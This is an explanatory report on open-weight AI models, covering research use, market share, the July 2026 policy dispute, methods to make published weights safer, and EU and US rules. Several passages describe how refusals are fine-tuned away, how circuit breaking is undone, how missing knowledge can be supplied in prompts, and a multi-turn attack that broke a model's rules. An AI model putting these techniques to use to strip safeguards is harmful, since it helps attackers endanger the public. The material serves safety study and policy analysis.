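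Many scientists use closed models, and their experiments are becoming impossible to repeat as developers retire those models. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers on language technology. Of those published since 2023, 53.6% used an open-weight model and 47.8% used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic; some used both. By June 2026, 71.6% of the papers with closed models relied on at least one version that its developer had marked for retirement, and 34.3% relied on at least one that was already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so readers often can't tell which model produced a result.

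Open weights also matter outside computer science. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million papers from all fields and found 157,446 that used language models in the research itself. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the papers that used a single family of models used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, often to compare them, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family.

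These numbers are weaker evidence about frontier models than they seem, because the median open-weight model in the papers that Dong and colleagues studied had 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about 350 times as many. A rule that stopped only frontier releases would not have affected most of this research. Safety research would lose the most, because a small model may lack the behaviour that makes a large one dangerous. Closed developers could reduce the loss by keeping old versions available or giving outsiders access to a model's internals, but they would then choose who studies their products.

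Dunivin also doubts that scientists are choosing openness for its own sake. Use of Llama and of France's Mistral models fell between 2025 and 2026, while use of Alibaba's Qwen rose. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". He is probably right about comparative studies, which commonly include Qwen, but the effect on other research outside China would be smaller. Among papers that used only one model family and had no visible link to China, Dunivin estimates that 9.2% used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5% used another open-weight model.

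### Concentration of power

If only a few companies have powerful models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and a government can influence everyone by pressuring those companies. Published weights give people another option. On security, Nvidia's letter argues that having only a few closed models creates single points of failure, and notes that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

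There is good evidence that open weights spread the work of adapting models among more developers. According to Hugging Face, companies accounted for about 70% of model development on its platform before 2022 and about 37% in 2025. Over the same period, models from independent developers rose from 17% to 39% of downloads. Many of these developers compress or fine-tune models that larger organisations trained.

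Few developers can still train a large model from scratch. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, says that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Their developers no longer depended on OpenAI or Anthropic, but they now depended on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish models. Taboga argues that power and profit also move to whoever owns the next scarce resource, such as chips, data centres or customer relationships. Many of those owners are already among the world's largest companies. Open weights are therefore a fairly strong check on a developer that overcharges or turns customers away, but a weak one on the companies that can afford to build the next model.

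Someone who fears a company with too much power may reasonably fear thousands of unknown people with a strong hacking model, too.

### How widely people use open weights

Chinese models now lead most public counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) says they overtook American models in the summer of 2025.

| What was counted | Figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' share of Hugging Face downloads over the past year | 41% | Hugging Face, March 2026 |
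| Share of OpenRouter tokens handled by four American companies' closed models | 23% | Taboga, week of 20 July 2026 |
| Chinese models' weekly usage on OpenRouter | 119.1 trillion tokens | People's Daily, 9–15 November 2026 |
| Total downloads of Chinese open models worldwide | over 10 billion | Chinese industry ministry, in People's Daily, November 2026 |

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Automated systems repeatedly download the same small models, which Hugging Face acknowledges inflates their counts, while a hosting company can download K3 once and serve thousands of customers. Most downloads are also of models far from the frontier. According to Wallstreetcn, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters make up 83% of downloads of models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion make up 1%. The ministry's figure of 10 billion is a running total, and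 People's Daily does not explain how the ministry calculated it.

OpenRouter measures use more directly, but its customers are mostly developers who can change models easily. Its figures leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, direct sales by the laboratories and every model that runs on a private machine. Results also differ between platforms. Long reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of requests on Vercel's platform in June 2026. Counting tokens also favours wordy models. Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million tokens to complete a set of tests, while the median model wrote 63 million.

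### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Fortune (2026) reported that it further narrowed the gap with American models. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some US officials were again considering steps that would amount to a ban on models like K3. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had already accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, defended open models in general that week but accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable.

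The letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" followed on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI abstained at first, then joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August, not including Anthropic.

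On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic released a statement by Amodei saying the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

The letter and Amodei's statement agree on more than the quarrel suggested. Both oppose a ban and hold that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, although Amodei limits the competition point to "some use cases". Both also want targeted rules against improper distillation, but the letter stresses that distillation is a normal technique, while Amodei stresses the industrial-scale copying of American models. He also wants to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment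 out of China, which the letter does not mention.

The letter and Amodei disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and also about when a government should step in. The letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions. Amodei wants mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. A test could in principle be the way to demonstrate a harm, but in practice it would burden open developers more. A closed developer whose model fails can add filters and monitor its users, while an open developer may have to keep the weights private.

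The administration then backed away from restrictions for now, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting.

### Who gains from each position

Nvidia's interest in selling chips for open models may be growing. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips, which makes the companies that host open models more valuable to Nvidia as customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers that run open models. Replit, another signatory, builds its products on other companies' models and would like them to be cheaper.

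Closed laboratories gain from limits on open rivals. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors on national security grounds while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Their push for restrictions fits poorly with the tone of Amodei's statement but does not contradict it, because restrictions can fall well short of a ban.

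Several companies have interests on both sides. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, yet all three signed the letter. OpenAI signed too, though it earns most of its money from closed models. Krywko reports that OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote in the same month that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". Research that looks independent can also have ties to the signatories. Nagle, for example, works at both MIT and the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.

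A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Anthropic had a commercial reason to warn about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but outside testers later found much the same ability. Nvidia has a commercial reason to claim that open weights lower prices, but OpenRouter's records support the claim. Each side also made an admission that did not help its case, and these admissions deserve extra trust. Nvidia and its co-signatories conceded that nobody can control weights after release, and Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition.

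## Can weights be made safer before they are published?

A developer can make some dangerous knowledge hard to recover from published weights, mainly by never letting the model learn it. The best evidence concerns biological knowledge and comes from models hundreds of times smaller than the largest open-weight ones. It is much less clear that the same approach would work for hacking. Before deciding whether to publish, a developer can also fine-tune a copy of its model towards harm to find out how dangerous others could make it.

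### What survives a download

Trained refusals are the only usual safeguard that comes with downloaded weights, and they are easy to remove. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers removed them from a copy of gpt-oss before the company published the model. They trained the copy by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of those requests and kept its general abilities.

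After gpt-oss was released, outsiders retrained it in much the same way. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the refusals removed appeared, and that Hugging Face offers thousands of such versions of open models in all. Someone who wants one can download it instead of retraining a model themselves.

A little extra fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals because they are superficial. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a "wrapper" on top of them. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, adds in a summary also titled *Deep Ignorance* that users can break such safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for another purpose. A lasting safeguard therefore has to limit the model's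 abilities, because anyone who holds the weights can train it to stop refusing.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, who work at EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, tested whether filtering a model's training text could prevent it from acquiring knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract terms that signal this subject from 24,453 biology documents. A simple program then kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could check the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing as training.

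The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the text and some on filtered text. Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more of the terms, without using the classifier.

The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Many were easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' general knowledge and their knowledge of school and college biology hardly changed.

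The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, for up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but filtering remained largely effective for all 10,000. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips and used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training, so a patient, well-funded attacker could run a much larger one.

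A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use facts it never learned in training if they are in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a summary of a scientific paper along with a question about it, the models answered well. A user who connects such a model to a search engine can supply much of what is missing. The researchers reply that a person who can find the right papers could also read them without the model. That is a fair answer for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, but a strong agent that finds, reads and combines hundreds of papers would give a beginner much more than a list of search results.

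Filtering probably also makes a model less useful to legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. The biology tests that showed little damage left out virology and medical genomics, because those subjects overlap too much with the removed material.

Evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous biology and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. With the refusals trained out of both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This suggests that a partial filter achieves little, but it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data is much milder than removing nearly all of it.

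Outsiders usually cannot tell how thoroughly a developer has filtered its training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, on OpenAI and Anthropic: "They are incredibly secretive." She attributes the secrecy to competition and to worries about copyright.

### Making removed abilities hard to restore

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer with a finished model would have to pay to train it again. Other methods try to suppress an ability after training. In circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to scramble its internal activity when a request involves the unwanted subject, and to leave that activity unchanged otherwise. A stronger variant also disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model not to produce it.

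In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering before any tampering. But it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so an attacker could undo it without dangerous documents. The same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the forbidden biology. The researchers did not try TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker, because it was expensive and delicate. Previous studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. They tried teaching their models false biology, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the scores it was meant to lower.

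Circuit breaking helps with filtering's main weakness. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering dangerous questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents, and a serious attacker would have good reason to use both.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), from September, separates two aims that earlier work often ran together. One is to remove an ability that the model already has, and the other is to prepare the model so that later fine-tuning cannot teach it a forbidden one. The paper calls the second aim largely unexplored. If θ stands for the published weights, and θ′ for any weights that an attacker can reach by fine-tuning them, the defender wants

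normal performance(θ) to be high, and forbidden performance(θ′) to be low for every reachable θ′

It is hard to make a safeguard that withstands every attack, because a defender can test only some attacks and an attacker needs only one that works. How far an attacker can change the weights also depends on their budget, and someone with enough money and data could train a new model from scratch. No safeguard in the weights can therefore make an ability impossible to restore, but a very good one would make restoring it cost about as much as training a new model.

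### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

Anthropic calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities. If a developer also wants a version that can discuss advanced virology with a vetted laboratory, it has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. The team, mostly from the software company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic.

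Each piece of training text normally adjusts weights throughout a model. Roland and colleagues' method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. It steers what the model learns from virology text into the virology module, so that the rest of the model learns as little virology as possible. Deleting the module leaves a model that performs almost as if it had never seen the text.

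They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Models with a module removed closely matched models trained on filtered data. As model size increased, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subject, while the difference on other subjects stayed small. According to AE Studio, the removal withstood the team's simulated attempts to fine-tune the knowledge back in. The same attack almost completely restored knowledge removed by a leading unlearning method.

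A developer could use GRAM to publish a model without its sensitive modules and offer the complete version to vetted users through hosted access. In the July Anthropic statement that called for mandatory testing, Amodei also named this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But it is at an early stage. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production model. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model the researchers tested. GRAM also imitates filtering, so it presumably has the same weakness, which is that users can supply the missing documents.

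### Why hacking ability is harder to leave out

Filters and modules work best when the danger lies in a narrow body of facts. Much dangerous biology concerns particular pathogens and laboratory methods, so a filter can detect it by its vocabulary. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill. Repairing a flaw in a program requires understanding how the flaw works, which a model can learn from ordinary code. Developers are unlikely to remove this skill from their models, because programming is one of the main things their customers pay for.

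The cybersecurity tests by Wallace and colleagues support the same conclusion. When gpt-oss failed at a hacking task, it was usually because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, or gave up too early on a promising approach. Developers have been working to fix these general faults in all their models for reasons unrelated to hacking, and the fixes also make the models better at hacking.

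A developer could still leave descriptions of past attacks out of the training data, and the results with GRAM's cybersecurity module suggest that small models lose knowledge this way. That would probably not stop a strong programming model from finding a new flaw. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that Mozilla had just published, so filtering its training data could not have kept them from it. For cybersecurity, then, a developer's main safeguard is deciding whether to publish the weights at all, and that decision requires a realistic measure of what others could do with them.

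### Testing the worst case before release

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the model refuses unsafe requests, but that rate is of little use if users can remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had skilled staff, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's best methods for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

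For biology, they removed the refusals and trained the model to search the web, answer expert questions and find mistakes in laboratory protocols. They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" for biological risk, the level at which a model gives beginners meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and lost on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web search.

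For cybersecurity, researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. No version of the model got through any of five simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI had also examined whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. It published gpt-oss in August 2025.

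Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models towards harm, so their comparison probably understated what attackers could already do and overstated how much gpt-oss would add. Other limits of the study would tend to make that addition look smaller, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try to restore the filtered biology text through further large-scale training.

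Such a test also becomes outdated, while the weights remain available. OpenAI found in 2025 that extra training hardly improved hacking ability. But Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which is much better at developing attack code, by fine-tuning alone. Few criminals could match Z.ai's training effort, but some governments could. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and warned developers not to judge a release by its marginal risk alone.

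OpenAI ran the test, set the threshold and made the decision itself. Özcan and colleagues object that nobody outside the company oversaw the process, and that a standard based on existing models shifts as new ones are released. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

### What Meta kept private and what it published

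*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al.) points out that in 2025 Meta published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. In April 2026, Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, only as a closed model.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets risk thresholds by how much a model would contribute to scenarios that could end in catastrophe. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, applies the framework to Meta's new model, Muse Spark. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, and rated the model "high risk" before safeguards. Under the framework, it could release such a model only if safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect and deter persistent misuse,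 and monitored users' behaviour over time. It then cleared Muse Spark for use in Meta AI, its own assistant.

That clearance was for a hosted service and did not amount to a ruling that the weights were unfit to publish. Still, Meta's reasoning would have made publication hard to defend, because it relied on safeguards that would not have survived publication. Even with the weights unmodified, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules in 44.6% of attempts.

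A developer that looked only at marginal risk might have decided differently. Meta also tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-source models on abilities whose absence could hold back a real attack. The best of the three scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats, 56.3 to 50.0, and lower on chemical ones, 53.3 to 66.7. By that measure, publishing Muse Spark might have added little biological risk, even though Meta considered the model high risk.

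Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from July, again rated the next version "high risk" before safeguards, this time for cybersecurity as well as for chemistry and biology. A month later, Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and presented open American models as an answer to Chinese ones.

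Meta published the weights on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model received additional safety training because its weights would be public, and that it met the framework's thresholds for release. The announcement does not mention any attempt to fine-tune the model towards harm, though Meta promises a full evaluation report. That test would be the most useful evidence, because the previous version was high risk before safeguards and fine-tuning removes safety training. The model also runs on two Apple desktop computers, so users can avoid hosting companies that might notice misuse.

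Meta has been slower to say whether it will publish the weights of its stronger models. On 2 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. By 12 October, it had also not said what it would do with Muse Wonder (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta says Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude.

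## What must a developer do before publishing weights, and what more is proposed?

As of December 2026, export controls aside, a developer doesn't need government permission to publish a model's weights in the European Union or the United States. EU law requires the developer of a very large model to test it and reduce its risks, and a regulator can fine developers who don't. California makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Several bills before Congress would let the government block a release.

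### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53, these developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models need only do the last two.

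To qualify for this relief, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence should therefore qualify, but Kimi K3's probably doesn't, because it requires large sellers of hosted access to sign a separate agreement.

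A developer gets no exemption under any licence if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as posing systemic risk. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including through simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model against theft, though this serves no purpose once anyone can download the weights.

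A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, release a model only if its risk stays within that limit, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on it. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. It therefore encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. Mistral has reportedly committed to the Code, while Meta refused to sign it in July 2025.

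The Code also calls for safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks and that suit the way the developer plans to release the model. Trained refusals alone would not meet this requirement. Taken literally, the requirement would stop a signatory from publishing a model that is dangerous without its refusals. But signatories set their own risk limits and are the first to assess their own models, so the requirement's effect depends largely on how closely the AI Office checks their work.

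Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Recalling an open-weight model would remove only the developer's own copy, so the threat of a fine before the model is released matters more than any order issued afterwards.

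The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a free download counts if it is part of a commercial activity. A foreign developer whose model poses systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. Some developers try to stay outside the Act. The licence for Tencent's Hunyuan models, for example, excludes the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the EU market takes on the model developer's duties.

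The guidelines treat someone who alters a model as the developer of a new one only if the changes took more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so someone who publishes a large model with its refusals removed has none of the duties described here.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. It treats open and closed models alike, because making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise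 their risk assessments for each new model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Neither law sets a safety standard that a model must pass. A large developer can break the law by ignoring its own framework or making false statements about risk, but it may publish a dangerous model's weights if its framework allows it. The draft Great American AI Act would bring much the same approach to federal law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would have to review their frameworks every year, publish any important change within 30 days, and issue a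 transparency report with each new frontier model.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

President Trump set up the current federal scheme on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, government agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for publishing a model.

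The administration finalised the framework's details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the framework would leave out open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons: a safety review may seem pointless if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards, and the administration wants American companies to publish more models that can compete with Chinese ones.

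The first reason is weak, because the federal tests measure what a model can do. A finding that a model can break into well-protected networks matters more when its weights are about to become public, since users will be able to remove its refusals. The second reason reflects a real policy choice, but an exemption for everyone also covers the Chinese models that the administration wants American ones to beat.

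The scheme may not be fully voluntary for closed developers. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls it "voluntary in name only", because the government could respond to a refusal with export controls or another intervention. Anthropic had already seen in June that export controls could take its models offline.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed a broader accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to control and monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

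The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord covers some companies that publish weights, including Meta and Nvidia. Amazon, the developer of Ergo, did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese developer.

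### Compulsory tests and licences

Proposals to test models before their weights are published predate the current dispute. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to set criteria for which open-weight models to test before release. Anthropic now wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes an independent review before any frontier model is released and further evaluation afterwards. It would define frontier models by both their capability and the computing power used to train them.

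Testing a model achieves little unless failing the test has consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule's effectiveness would be limited by CAISI's staffing and tools.

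In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that had appeared by early December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

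The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A model would have to meet government safety standards before its developer could use it internally or release it. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against others. That liability would not obviously cover an attack that a criminal deliberately carried out with a downloaded model. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, longer than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones.

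Under the MONITOR Act, independent organisations would test each advanced model, and the developer would need a licence to release it. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards.

If the regulator does nothing, a developer that needs a licence can't publish its model, whereas a developer subject only to a power to block can. This difference is especially important for open weights because a regulator that reacts a week late can still stop a hosted service but can't retrieve downloaded weights. However, a licence requirement would let a slow or politically motivated regulator hold back harmless models simply by not answering. In the United States, it might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could carry out a ban on open-weight models at all.

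### Releasing in stages

Developers can also give access to a few people at first and widen it as they learn more about the risks. Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has published a plan to do this. According to SmarterX, the plan starts with a monitored API and ends with full publication of the weights, and the company would move forward only when the evidence supports it.

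The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* proposes making this a common standard. Models below certain risk thresholds would face few restrictions, and more capable ones would need progressively stronger evidence of safety. Public AI safety institutes would lead the work on the thresholds. For the riskiest models, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could experiment with the models on a protected computer without receiving the weights.

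Vetted downloads would let outsiders do research that a hosted service doesn't allow, but one careless or dishonest recipient could make the weights public. Having researchers use the weights on a protected computer avoids most of that risk but gives them somewhat less freedom to experiment.

Early access helps defenders only if it lasts long enough for them to fix what they find, so a rule could set a minimum period. But if another developer released a comparable model during that period, attackers would get similar abilities anyway.

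### A safe harbour in exchange for open releases

Leading laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together on security threats and against distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a safe harbour that would protect them from antitrust liability if they published capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

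The proposal would therefore encourage publication, whereas the bills in Congress would restrict it. It would also help businesses plan around future American models, which now appear irregularly. But its antitrust safe harbour would not protect a developer that was sued because its published model helped someone carry out an attack. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that there is no precedent for whether releasing such a model would be negligent. Laboratories would also have a reason to want the independent evaluation to be easy, because their antitrust protection would depend on releasing models that pass it.

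| Proposal | Who decides | On what test | If the developer fails or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Government evaluators apply federal safety standards | The government can block the model; developers are liable for some harms |
| MONITOR Act | New federal regulator | Independent organisations test the model | No licence, so no lawful release |
| FRONTIER Act | New federal regulator | Independent organisations test the model, without binding federal standards | The government can block the model |
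| Staged release | The developer, or safety institutes under a common standard | Evidence of safety at each stage | Access stays limited |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Independent evaluators | Risk evaluation before each scheduled release | No antitrust protection |

### How the rules would apply to a Chinese model

Suppose that a company in Beijing wants to publish a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3. Both the EU and California thresholds depend on training compute, which researchers commonly estimate as

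training compute ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × training tokens

Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token. If the model uses 5% of its weights at a time, or 140 billion, as Amazon's Ergo does, it would cross the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 12 trillion tokens and California's threshold of 10^26 after about 119 trillion. If it used only 3%, it would cross the EU threshold after about 20 trillion. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025, so a model of this size would probably cross the EU threshold but not California's. Reinforcement learning after the initial training would add to the total.

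In the EU, the company would then have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative, evaluate the model and reduce its risks, whatever the model's licence. The Commission could fine the company for ignoring these duties. The fine would be hard to collect if the company had no assets or customers in Europe, but a company that sold hosted access there would have revenue to lose.

In California, the company would have no duties under SB 53 if the model stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Above that level, it would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million, it would need a safety framework. New York's rules would be similar from January. The federal testing scheme reportedly would not cover the model, and the company has not signed the White House accord.

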